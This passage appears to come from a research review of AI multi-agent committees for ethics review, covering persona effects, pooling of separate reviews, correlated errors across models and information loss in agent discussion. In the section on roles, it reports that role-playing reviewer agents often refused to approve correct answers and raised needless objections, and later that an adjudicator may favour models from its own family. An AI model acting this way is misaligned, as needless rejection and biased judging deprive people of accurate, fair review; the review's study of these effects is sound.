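Lu and colleagues tested the system on 2,000 hospital records. The scores below are macro F1, which combines precision and coverage on a scale of 0 to 100.

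| Model | One agent | Several agents, identical prompts | Fixed specialists | Specialists chosen per case (CAMP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.7 | 85.8 | 82.8 | 87.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8 | 74.0 | 75.5 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 81.1 | 78.2 | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.0 | not tested | not tested | 91.3 |

On Llama, agents with identical prompts achieved about four-fifths of CAMP's gain over a single agent, and they beat the fixed specialists. On Gemma, choosing specialists for each case was no better than using the same ones throughout. The gain was clearest on GPT-OSS, the smallest model, and was only 1.4 points on GPT-5.4, the strongest. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing specialists, because CAMP also lets them abstain and has the attending physician settle conflicts. In a smaller test on 200 records, performance improved as specialists were added, up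 to three, and then levelled off.

An ethics committee could use the same idea, as Mirror apparently does. But CAMP's specialists choose from a list of candidate diagnoses, while an ethics reviewer has to identify the problems first. The agent that assembles the panel can only call in experts on problems it has identified. A study of inherited disease obviously needs a geneticist, but the agent has little reason to appoint someone to speak for migrant workers if the dossier never mentions them, even if most of the participants will be migrants.

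### Whether roles improve the results

Tests on questions with known answers have found modest benefits at best. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested expert roles with nine models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the role improved performance or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks. In many tasks, an expert in an unrelated field did about as well as one in the right field. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, did more harm, significantly reducing performance in up to 59% of tasks, in some cases by almost 30 percentage points. This is a reason to test Mirror's practice of assigning its experts a gender at random.

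Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer drawback. Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. On open-ended writing tasks scored by another language model, long descriptions raised scores in five of eight categories. The roles improved tone, structure and adherence to instructions. Hu and colleagues suggest that the description puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. An elaborate role could therefore make an ethics report read more like an expert's while making its content slightly worse. The models in both studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the size of these effects may have changed.

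In more recent experiments, Yang and colleagues removed the roles from teams of three agents. With roles, one agent planned, one solved a mathematics problem and one reviewed the solution. Without them, all three usually solved the problem, but the team's first answer was no less accurate, and for one of the three models tested it was about five percentage points more accurate. However, all the agents in a team ran on the same model, and a mathematics problem has one answer. In ethics review, dividing the work could still help by making the agents examine different parts of a dossier.

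A role can also make an agent too critical. In the same experiments, one role-playing reviewer often refused to approve an answer, plausibly because an agent told to criticise will look for flaws. In *MARS* (2025), reviewers told to be conservative or aggressive did no better on most tasks than reviewers without personas, and the aggressive ones often objected needlessly to correct answers. In an ethics committee, an agent playing a legal expert would lower precision if its role led it to report legal problems that don't exist. Roles can shift the verdict as well. In *PeerCheck* (2026), models reviewed academic papers in different roles, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the maximum rating in 57.7% of cases when it played a PhD student.

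*InnoEval* (2026), however, reports that adding reviewer personas consistently improved the evaluation of research ideas. Those personas differed in more than their instructions, because the system also hid some search results from each persona based on how much it was supposed to know. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), giving agents roles from the wrong field usually hurt performance more than changing which agents could communicate. This shows that a bad role can hurt performance, but it doesn't show that a good role is better than no role.

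Only one of these comparisons concerns finding ethical issues. In *GPT versus Humans*, Rousi, Mäkitalo and colleagues (2024) held workshops on the ethics of household robots that use language models. Eleven researchers took part in the human workshops, and two teams of three GPT-3.5 agents took part in separate ones. The agents mostly repeated concerns from existing AI ethics guidelines, while the humans put more weight on new themes such as deviance and unethical corporate conduct. The comparison was uneven because the humans discussed a specific home with two robot vacuum cleaners and a new robot arm, while the agents received only a one-line project description. GPT-3.5 is also far behind current models. Still, the result fits the idea that a role brings out what a model already associates with it, and a model may associate the role of ethicist with the standard list of principles.

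### Staying in role

An agent may also stop playing its role. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed explanation is that the role prompt at the beginning loses influence as the text after it grows. Debate may make this worse. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a finding that instructions to debate made personas less stable when several agents talked to each other. A detailed prompt seems to help, though. In *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* (2026), agents with a clear description of their persona and task rebutted each other more and kept their positions more consistently. The main study of *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), a system for teaching ethics through group discussion, began only after pilot users reported that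 the agents represented their perspectives consistently.

ADEPT's personas speak only twice before they vote, so they have little time to drift. They may still give in to each other, and a changed vote alone doesn't show whether an agent drifted or was persuaded. The Virtue Ethicist argued from virtues in both debates, which suggests that it stayed in role while changing its mind. *SPASM* (2026) offers a way to check for drift. Before each turn, the model is given the role prompt and the conversation so far in a separate call, and it answers fixed questions about the persona. These answers are kept out of the conversation. If they change from those the model gave at the start, the agent has drifted. For an ethics committee, the questions should be about the agent's principles rather than its current verdict, because a good argument should be able to change the verdict.

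### Speaking for other people

An agent can stay in role and still misrepresent the people it speaks for. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) finds that models often stereotype marginalised groups, especially when playing nonbinary, Hispanic or Middle Eastern people. The models tended to describe Black personas in terms of resilience and to treat ethnic identity as the main fact about anyone who was not white. The wording of the prompt changed how often this happened. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) cites earlier work reporting that personas written by language models can seem informative and consistent while relying on stereotypes and lacking the emotional nuance of personas written by people.

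Simulated groups are also too uniform. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes research in which models exaggerated a group's typical traits and understated the differences among its members. Running the same stakeholder prompt several times would probably not solve this. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) cites studies in which personas did not reliably reproduce the diversity of real human assessors.

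ADEPT's advocate avoids some of these problems because its file describes a position based on equality law and the UN disability convention rather than a disabled person's personality. It still presents disabled people as having a single view of triage, although they may disagree. The advocate is also instructed to draw on lived experience, and the nurse to ask what its bedside experience indicates. A language model has neither kind of experience, so it may invent some to follow these instructions. A better prompt could have the agent list what it would need to ask disabled patients or nurses. Zohny proposes peer review of personas. For stakeholder roles, the reviewers would have to include members of the group being represented.

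### Plural values or a checklist in costume

Supporters of role-playing committees value them for making moral disagreement visible. Zohny describes ADEPT as a laboratory that maps a disagreement, not an oracle that resolves it. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) likewise gives its agents different ethical theories, rights and duties. The debate system in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) lets users change the judging agent's ethical framework. A single unattributed opinion hides its ethical premises, but if a report attributes an objection to a duty-based view, a reader who rejects that view can discount the objection or see what they would have to give up to accept it.

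A sceptic would answer that a persona is just a checklist presented as a character. The advocate usefully asked whether the survival scores penalise disability, but anyone could put that question to a model without inventing an advocate. One model could also work through the questions of all six roles. Personas may even do harm by giving a model's guesses the authority of a profession or a community. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) warns that a model tends to fall back on a default persona wherever the prompt leaves a value unstated. Six personas may therefore share most of their assumptions, so using them doesn't guarantee real plurality.

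The sceptic has the better case at present about finding issues, because the tests give little reason to think that a professional title adds much, while a specific question can clearly direct a reviewer to something it would otherwise miss. Roles matter more for verdicts, because the Deontologist and the Consequentialist can agree on every fact in a case and still need different rules for deciding it. A direct test would give agents the same dossiers and prompt them with the title alone, the questions alone, or both. If the questions alone found as many real issues as the two together, developers could drop the titles from the review stage and keep the ethical theories for the vote.

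## Separate reviews and the rules for combining them

In the simplest committee, the reviewer agents never communicate. Each reads the dossier and lists the issues it finds, and a program or another agent combines the lists. Such a committee can find more issues than a single reviewer only if its members find different ones and the rule for combining their lists keeps them. Mirror's experts also start with separate reviews.

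### How coverage grows with more reviewers

Suppose each reviewer has the same probability *p* of finding any given real issue in a dossier, independently of the others. One reviewer misses an issue with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At least one of them finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is also the expected coverage of the pooled list.

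If each reviewer finds 40% of the issues, two reviewers find 64% between them and six find 95%. The gains shrink because each new reviewer finds 40% of a smaller remainder. The second reviewer adds 24 percentage points and the sixth adds three.

This calculation assumes that every issue is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each issue in one half of the set and no chance of finding those in the other half. The average is still 40%, so testing single reviewers would not distinguish the two situations. But in the second situation, a committee could never find more than half of the issues, however many reviewers it had.

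| Reviewers | Coverage if all issues are equally visible | Coverage if no reviewer can see half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | 50% |
| 6 | 95% | 50% |

In the sleep study, all six reviewers might mention the pressure on the students, while none asks whether the location data also show where the students' partners live. Copies of one model are especially likely to miss the same issues. For a given average detection rate, even smaller differences in how easy the issues are to notice lower the coverage of the pooled list, because the reviewers keep finding the same easy ones.

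Agreement between the lists does not reveal the shared blind spot. If a dossier has ten issues and each reviewer finds four on average, two independent reviewers will have only one or two issues in common. Two reviewers with the blind spot will have about three in common, which could lead someone to conclude wrongly that they have found nearly everything. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes this point about pairs of models that check claims. When both accept a claim, their agreement cannot show whether they are both right or have made the same mistake.

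### How many reviewers must agree

Reviewers also raise unfounded concerns, such as a demand for parental consent in a study with only adult participants. Whoever combines the lists has to decide how many reviewers must raise a concern before it goes into the report.

Suppose six independent reviewers each find any given real issue with probability 0.4 and raise any given unfounded concern with probability 0.1. For the precision column below, also suppose that the dossier has ten real issues and twenty possible unfounded concerns.

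| Rule | Real issues kept | Unfounded concerns kept | Precision of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 40% | 10% | 67% |
| Keep everything | 95% | 47% | 50% |
| At least two of six | 77% | 11% | 77% |
| At least three of six | 46% | 2% | 93% |
| At least four of six | 18% | 0.1% | 99% |

Keeping every concern that any reviewer raises catches nearly all the real issues, but half the concerns in the report are unfounded. Requiring at least two reviewers to raise a concern drops the real issues that only one reviewer found. Any of the six reviewers could be the only one to find an issue, each with probability 0.4 × 0.6⁵, so the rule lowers coverage by about 19 percentage points. It also removes three-quarters of the unfounded concerns, and it still beats a single reviewer on both coverage and precision. A majority rule, which requires four of the six reviewers, finds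 less than half as many real issues as a single reviewer.

Majority voting has a better reputation than this because people mostly use it for verdicts. The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, shows that when independent voters are each right more than half the time, the majority of a larger group is right more often. If five reviewers each have a 70% chance of choosing the correct verdict, their majority chooses it 84% of the time. When voters are each right less than half the time, a larger group makes the majority worse. A reviewer may well be right more often than not when choosing between approval and rejection, but will often miss an issue that it has to think of unprompted.

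A reviewer's silence also shouldn't count as a vote against an issue, since the reviewer may never have considered it. A committee can avoid this confusion by pooling all the concerns, then showing the whole list to each reviewer separately and asking which ones are real. Suppose each reviewer endorses a real issue with probability 0.8 and an unfounded one with probability 0.2. A majority vote would then keep 90% of the real issues on the pooled list and 2% of the unfounded concerns. Over both steps, the committee would report 86% of all the real issues and less than 1% of the unfounded concerns, without its members reading each other's arguments. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation again assumes independence.

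If the reviewers share a blind spot, a strict rule may remove few of the issues they find. In the earlier example, where half the issues are invisible to them, requiring four of six reviewers to flag an issue still keeps 45% of the real issues, because the reviewers nearly always agree about the visible ones. A developer who sees the list barely shrink under a majority rule might conclude that the results are reliable, when the six reviewers provide little more information than one would.

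The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A missed issue can harm a participant, while an unfounded concern wastes a reader's time, which is a reason to set the threshold low. But a low threshold also produces longer lists of concerns, which take more time to read. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers. At ICLR, a machine learning conference, reviews by a GPT model covered 52% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised, while one human reviewer covered 27% of the other humans' concerns. However, the GPT reviews contained a median of 36 concerns and the human reviews 11, and adjusting for length removed most of the GPT model's advantage. Six reviews of that length would give a human committee more than 200 entries to read before anyone merged the duplicates.

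### What eight models missed together

Peer review of scientific papers offers a test of how much AI reviewers gain from pooling their lists. As in ethics review, several people read a document separately and list its weaknesses, and someone then makes a decision based on their reviews. But peer reviewers look for flaws in methods and arguments rather than risks to participants, so the numbers may not carry over to ethics review.

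Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had up to eight models from different families (developers' lines of related models) review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. The panel included Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Individual models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as the human reviewers' scores agreed with each other, but combining the models added surprisingly little. All eight missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had raised. As a panel, they scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans.

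A weakness that a human reviewer raised may not be real. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) notes that the main measure of omissions also gave the models no credit for concerns that only they had raised. Finding 53% to 67% of the human concerns is also a reasonable result compared with what one person finds. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found that one human reviewer recovered about 26% of another's criticisms, and one AI reviewer about 27%.

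The extra reviewers contributed disappointingly little. If eight independent reviewers each found 27% of the weaknesses, together they would find 92%. Wei and colleagues observed about the coverage that two to four such reviewers would achieve. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different papers, models and ways of matching criticisms.

Wei and colleagues also tested AI adjudicators as area chairs, the conference officials who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision. According to Newsroom America, all nine adjudicators disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they had AI reviews and on 5.8% when they had human reviews. In one case, all nine wanted to accept a paper the conference had rejected when they had the AI reviews, but most agreed with the rejection when they had the human ones.

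Some of this difference would exist even if the AI reviews had been as good as the human ones. The conferences based their decisions on the human reviews, so adjudicators who read those reviews were more likely to reach the same decisions. But the result still matters for ethics committees, because an adjudicator who relies on the reviews is unlikely to notice a problem that every review omits, and adding eight more adjudicators won't help much.

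In the study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The individual criticisms overlapped by 21% for pairs of AI reviewers and 3% for pairs of human reviewers, on a different measure from the recovery rates above. The instructions may have contributed to the gap between AI and human pairs, because each AI reviewer could raise at most five points per paper, and three models that each pick the most prominent problems will tend to pick the same ones. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing that a human had raised. An AI reviewer may therefore add more to a human committee than to another AI reviewer.

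Human reviewers may be losing some of their independence as well. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measured how many problems two reviews of the same ICLR paper shared, as a percentage of the shorter list. The average rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. The third review of a paper added 6.1 new problems in the first year and 5.5 in the second, although reviews had not become shorter. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as containing AI text overlapped more than unflagged pairs, but the overlap rose among unflagged reviews too. The cause is uncertain because the detector also flags many human reviews that an AI has only polished.

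### How many votes a panel is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used a simpler task to measure the effect of shared errors. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 questions, the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. For *k* judges, it is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The result ranges from *k* votes when φ is 0 to one vote when φ is 1. Kohli found a φ of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

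The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. More complex vote weighting closed at most 11% of that gap. Unanimous answers were wrong in 9.1% of cases, whereas independent errors would have made that about 0.02%. By the same formula, ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset.

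Kohli's task has only three possible answers, so models that err can easily choose the same wrong one. Ethics reviewers write open-ended lists, so their errors may be less alike. The panel also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though newer models aren't necessarily more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across developers.

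Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, disputes that the models themselves are the main cause. Models often failed on the same items in a set of 27,842, but their failures were almost uncorrelated once Zinner adjusted for each item's difficulty. Kohli made a similar adjustment and found that difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset.

Kohli and Zinner seem to disagree because they measured difficulty differently. Kohli used the amount of disagreement among human annotators. Zinner used an item-response model, which infers difficulty from the pattern of the models' own answers. By that measure, a question that nearly every model gets wrong is difficult even if people find it easy, so adjusting for difficulty can hide the blind spots that a committee should worry about.

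An issue that every reviewer misses is absent from the pooled list whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. If the issue is hard for everyone, the committee needs a better reviewer or a specialist, whereas an ordinary human member might immediately notice an issue that only language models overlook.

### Whether mixing model families helps

The evidence suggests that building the committee from several companies' models helps only a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* reports an average error correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The researchers measured these errors with probes, small classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. By the formula above, six reviewers are worth 2.1 independent votes at a correlation of 0.36 and 2.6 at 0.26.

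Other results are less encouraging. In Kohli's panel, pairs of models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including diversifying the models, highlighting missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

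Training separate copies of one model doesn't easily make their votes independent either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested two judges trained the same way from the same base model, with different random starting points. Adding the second judge to a panel was equivalent to adding 0.11 of an independent vote. Mirror's experts differ even less because they share a single set of weights.

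Mixing model families worked much better in a study of systematic reviews, which collect all the research on a medical question. In *Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews* (Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade, 2026), three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decided which of 66,622 records met the selection criteria of 28 reviews. For each criterion, each model said whether the record met it, did not meet it or was unclear, and explained why. A separate language model scored how positive each answer was, and the simplest way of combining the three models was to average these scores. For reviews of diagnostic tests, averaging could in theory save 68% of the reading while still finding 95% of the relevant studies, compared with 53% for the best single model. Any two of the models also did better together than either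 did alone.

Two features of this task may explain the better result. The average used graded scores, which may preserve a difference between firm and hedged answers that a count of yes and no answers would lose. The models also answered specific questions about each record and didn't have to come up with the criteria, which is closer to Mirror's rule-checking mode than to open-ended issue identification. The comparison didn't include a panel of three runs of one model, so some of the gain may come from averaging alone.

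A company's name is a poor guide to how a model errs. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a model from Google's Gemma family and a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. A second model helped most when it erred differently from the first, which in this experiment meant pairing a model that tended to avoid definite verdicts with one that readily gave them. The experiment had only six arms, so the pattern may not hold generally. A developer choosing reviewers for an ethics committee would do better to test the candidates on dossiers with known issues and pick models that miss different ones, even if the same company made them.

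### What a secretary does beyond counting

A program can count votes only after someone has decided which concerns are the same. One reviewer may write that students will find it hard to refuse, and another that recruitment by a teacher is coercive. If the secretary lists these as separate concerns, the report becomes repetitive. If the rule keeps only concerns raised by at least two reviewers, both entries are dropped even though the reviewers agree. Merging concerns too freely removes detail. For example, a student's difficulty in refusing to join and her fear of leaving halfway through are related, but they need different changes to the protocol.

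Gusev's procedure is a reasonable model for this step. A language model first breaks each review into claims, each identifying one problem that needs one fix. It then groups two claims only if they state the same problem in the same part of the paper. Gusev compared the groupings with the majority judgment of three other models. The majority rejected about 16% of the procedure's links, and the procedure missed about 22% of the links that the majority made. Errors of that size would noticeably affect a vote count. The check also used models rather than people, so it could not detect mistakes that all the models share.

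#### Ranking by severity

A merged list may still be too long, and its most serious entry may be near the bottom. DIAGPaper, a system that finds weaknesses in AI papers, returns only the most severe. Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *DIAGPaper*, gave each reviewer agent a criterion instead of a professional role, for example whether the results include error margins. An agent that plays the paper's author then contests each weakness with evidence from the text, for up to three rounds. On average, about 60% of the weaknesses do not survive. The system ranks the rest by this score:

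severity = 0.5 × impact + 0.3 × validity + 0.2 × evidence

Validity and evidence come from the exchange with the author agent. Impact is the frequency of the weakness's category in area chairs' summaries divided by its frequency in individual reviews. Zou and colleagues calculated this ratio from more than 15,000 papers. A category scores highly if area chairs tend to include it in their summaries when reviewers raise it.

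In an ablation, checking each weakness against the paper contributed more than ranking, and the information from past decisions contributed very little. The full system had an F1 score of 50.2. The score fell to 45.2 without the author agent, which does the checking, and to 48.5 without the ranking step. Removing only the impact term, which uses the past decisions, reduced it to 49.9.

An ethics committee with access to earlier committees' records could calculate impact from the changes those committees required. The score would then reflect what they neglected as well as what they prioritized. If they seldom acted on risks to participants' relatives, for example, such concerns would rank lower. The score also gives every concern in a category the same impact, so a missing phone number on a consent form could rank as highly as a form that conceals a serious risk. A secretary for ethics review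 should instead estimate how much harm the particular problem could do, how likely that harm is and how many people it would affect.

#### Comparing reasons

Votes also don't measure the quality of the arguments. If six copies of a model repeat one weak argument, they add six votes without adding any further reasons. CREA, which advises people on moral dilemmas, tries to weigh the reasons themselves. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (Kim and Ahn, 2026) describes its procedure, which has up to twenty steps. At five of them, one model drafts a response and four models from other companies write their own. The first model then merges all five into one analysis that attributes each view to its source. The system also scores the considerations for and against each possible judgement. It adopts a judgement only if the support exceeds the opposition by at least 30 points,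 and otherwise goes through a further adjustment step.

Kim and Ahn compared versions of the system on 20 dilemmas, running each version 500 times. Splitting the procedure among specialised agents that all used the same model did not significantly improve the consistency of the advice, its justification or its fit with ethical principles. Adding the other models improved all three. The most elaborate version, which could also look up ethical principles and its own past cases, scored 0.21 points higher than a single agent on a five-point scale for justification.

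The five models that had contributed to the advice also gave the scores, and no ethicist took part in the comparison. A model may well rate an analysis as better justified if it includes the model's own view. The experiment also concerned verdicts on dilemmas, so it does not show whether comparing reasons helps a committee find issues. The method could still be useful after the lists are pooled, when the secretary decides whether a concern is sound.

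An agent with this much discretion can introduce errors. Akinseloyin and colleagues tested a larger Gemini model as an adjudicator that either decided on the best answer itself or graded each model's answer, with the grades used as weights in an average. The weighted average did better on most of the important measures, probably because it kept more of the different views. But neither method was clearly better than a plain average, and on the diagnostic reviews the adjudicator cost $653, compared with $44 for the average. The adjudicator also rated the small Gemini model best in about half the cases. That model was the strongest of the three overall, so the preference may have been justified, but the researchers warn that an adjudicator may favour models from its own family.

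### Concerns that only one reviewer raised

Concerns with a single supporter are the hardest for a secretary to handle. Misattributed parentage, the most important concern in Mirror's published cases, came from only one expert. In the example with six independent reviewers, a secretary that drops every concern raised by only one reviewer loses about 19% of the real issues.

Most concerns raised by only one reviewer are nevertheless unfounded. With ten real issues and twenty possible false ones, the committee would produce about nine such concerns, two of them real and seven unfounded. A human reader who went through all nine would waste most of the effort, and one who found them in the main list might start to distrust the rest of it. This is a good reason to put them in a separate minority section. That section should be sorted by severity, because a one-in-five chance that a drug interaction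 could kill a participant justifies a phone call to the investigator, while the same chance that a consent form has an awkward sentence does not.

Zou and colleagues offer a little evidence that unusual concerns can be sound. Three doctoral students examined 50 weaknesses that AI systems had raised and human reviewers had not. They judged 89% of the weaknesses raised by one system, DIAGPaper, to be valid. Because the test included five systems, that figure is probably based on only about ten examples. Most of DIAGPaper's mistakes were plausible points that demanded too much of the paper, which ethics committees also have to avoid.

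An AI committee can easily record dissent, as Chinese committees must. A useful entry would quote the reviewer, because a secretary's paraphrase may weaken the point, and would link to the passage that prompted the concern. It should also record whether the other reviewers considered the same concern. If the other five considered whether the location data expose the students' partners and explained why the protocol prevents it, the concern is probably weak. If they never considered it, their silence is little evidence against it, and the secretary can ask them about it.

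## What discussion changes

When a secretary asks the other reviewers about a concern that only one of them raised, they can pool facts that only some of them hold. In the sleep study, one reviewer may have noticed that the app records a location every minute, and another that the students come from small villages. Together these facts suggest that the data could identify people. Reviewers can also answer each other's concerns. One who thinks the protocol ignores students who withdraw may drop the point when a colleague quotes the paragraph that covers them. Discussion can also help reviewers distinguish a fault in the study from a missing document. If the data protection plan is missing, the committee only has to ask for it, but if the plan lets the professor see where each student sleeps, the study has to change.

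DIAGPaper's checking step offers some evidence for the second benefit, although its reviewers argue with an author agent rather than with each other. Most research on discussion between agents concerns tasks other than ethics review, so it applies here only by analogy.

### Facts that only one member holds

Psychologists study how groups pool knowledge with a task called a hidden profile, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Each member receives some facts that everyone shares and some that nobody else has. *Consilience* (2026) explains that the shared facts favour a plausible but inferior option, and only the combined private facts reveal the best one. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) points out that a majority vote therefore cannot replace exchanging information. Human groups often choose wrongly because they neglect facts that only one member knows.

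Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents choose a place of refuge. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one of four facts that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge to West City, a dam upstream is about to release water, a truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and a fire has blocked the truck. North Hill is the right choice, but no agent can work that out from its own facts.

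Li and colleagues gave three of the tasks to people as well as to GPT-4.1. The table shows how often they chose correctly.

| | Private facts, before discussion | Private facts, after discussion | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about half of the gap for people and about a third for GPT-4.1. Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups with divided information were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with complete information. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents did best, at 67.1%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but larger models and those with better individual reasoning were not reliably better at pooling facts.

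The agents could use the facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 3.7% of the time after an ordinary discussion, and 92.6% when the program attached all of each agent's facts to its first message. Adding a secretary agent that summarised each round raised accuracy only to 24.1%, presumably because it could not summarise facts that nobody had mentioned. A short procedure raised accuracy to 80.0%, although its instructions didn't reveal that the agents had different information. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

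Adding agents or rounds did not have the same effect. The benefit of discussion was 35 percentage points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven, though the larger groups had different tasks. On the three tasks above, GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds and worse with 20, but the difference may be due to chance.

In Mirror, every expert reads the same dossier, so the documents do not create a hidden profile. A developer would create one by dividing a long dossier among the agents or by letting each search the literature separately. If the whole dossier fits into one model's input, these results are a reason to give all of it to every reviewer. Reviewers of the same text still notice different things, and the group can't use an observation that stays in one agent's notes, just as it can't use a fact that only one agent has. The simplest remedy is to show every reviewer all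 the others' lists of observations before discussion begins.

### Facts that drop out of the conversation

Even a fact that an agent has stated may be lost later in the discussion. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tracked individual facts through discussions using a method called DelibTrace. Their ethics cases are 710 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts on which human readers had disagreed.

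GPT-5 first broke each post into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information and make sense on their own. It marked facts as critical if they could influence the answer to the question "Is the author wrong?" An average post had about twelve facts, eight of them critical. GPT-5 then grouped the facts into four overlapping selections, each meant to represent what a person who knows part of the story would know. Each agent received one selection and an assigned answer, yes or no, and wrote an opening statement. The agents then held three rounds of discussion, in which they could change their answers.

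After each round, GPT-5 checked which facts the agents' latest statements still contained. Retention for the whole group is the share of the original facts that at least one agent still mentions. The team also measured how divided the agents were, using stance entropy:

H = −Σ p(θ) log p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the proportion of agents with answer θ. With logarithms to base 2, H is 1 if the agents are evenly split, 0.65 if one in six disagrees with the rest, and 0 if they all agree.

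Stance entropy fell from round to round, and the group lost facts at the same time. The table shows how well the group retained critical facts in the ethics cases when all agents could read each other's statements.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The paper's abstract reports that discussion erased up to 72% of critical facts. That figure comes from GPT-4.1 discussing news stories in layouts where each agent could read only its neighbours' statements. In the ethics cases, the two newer models lost less than a quarter of them. GPT-4.1 also seems unusually brief. Its descriptions of news articles averaged 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

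Brevity explains only part of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their statements on the news stories three times without reading anyone else's, the share of critical facts they included fell by 19 percentage points, compared with 68 points in discussion. Agents in discussion had to respond to several others in a single paragraph, which left less room for their own facts. They also could not look at their original facts again after the opening statement. Each agent saw only its own last statement and those of the others, so it could not recover a fact missing from all of them. A reviewer agent that can reopen the dossier in every round should lose fewer facts.

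Retention scores for individual agents are much lower, between 0.18 and 0.39 in the same discussions, partly because of how they are calculated. The score divides the number of facts that an agent received and still mentions by the number that it either received or now mentions. In one published case, a woman decides not to remind her boyfriend again that his passport has expired, although they have both paid for a trip abroad. One agent started with six facts and later mentioned three, two of its own and one it had not received. The added fact raised the denominator from six to seven, so the agent scored 2/7, or 0.29. An agent that mentioned all its original facts and also some learned from its colleagues would therefore score below 1.

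The details lost in discussion may be the ones an ethics committee needs. On a five-point scale of abstraction, the surviving facts averaged 2.73 and the lost ones 2.33, so agents tended to keep general points and drop specifics. GPT-5 judged that the facts left after the third round would seriously mislead a reader in 64.5% of the ethics cases. These judgements depend on GPT-5's own choice of which facts were critical, which is not very reliable. Human annotators matched that choice about 77% of the time and agreed only moderately with one another.

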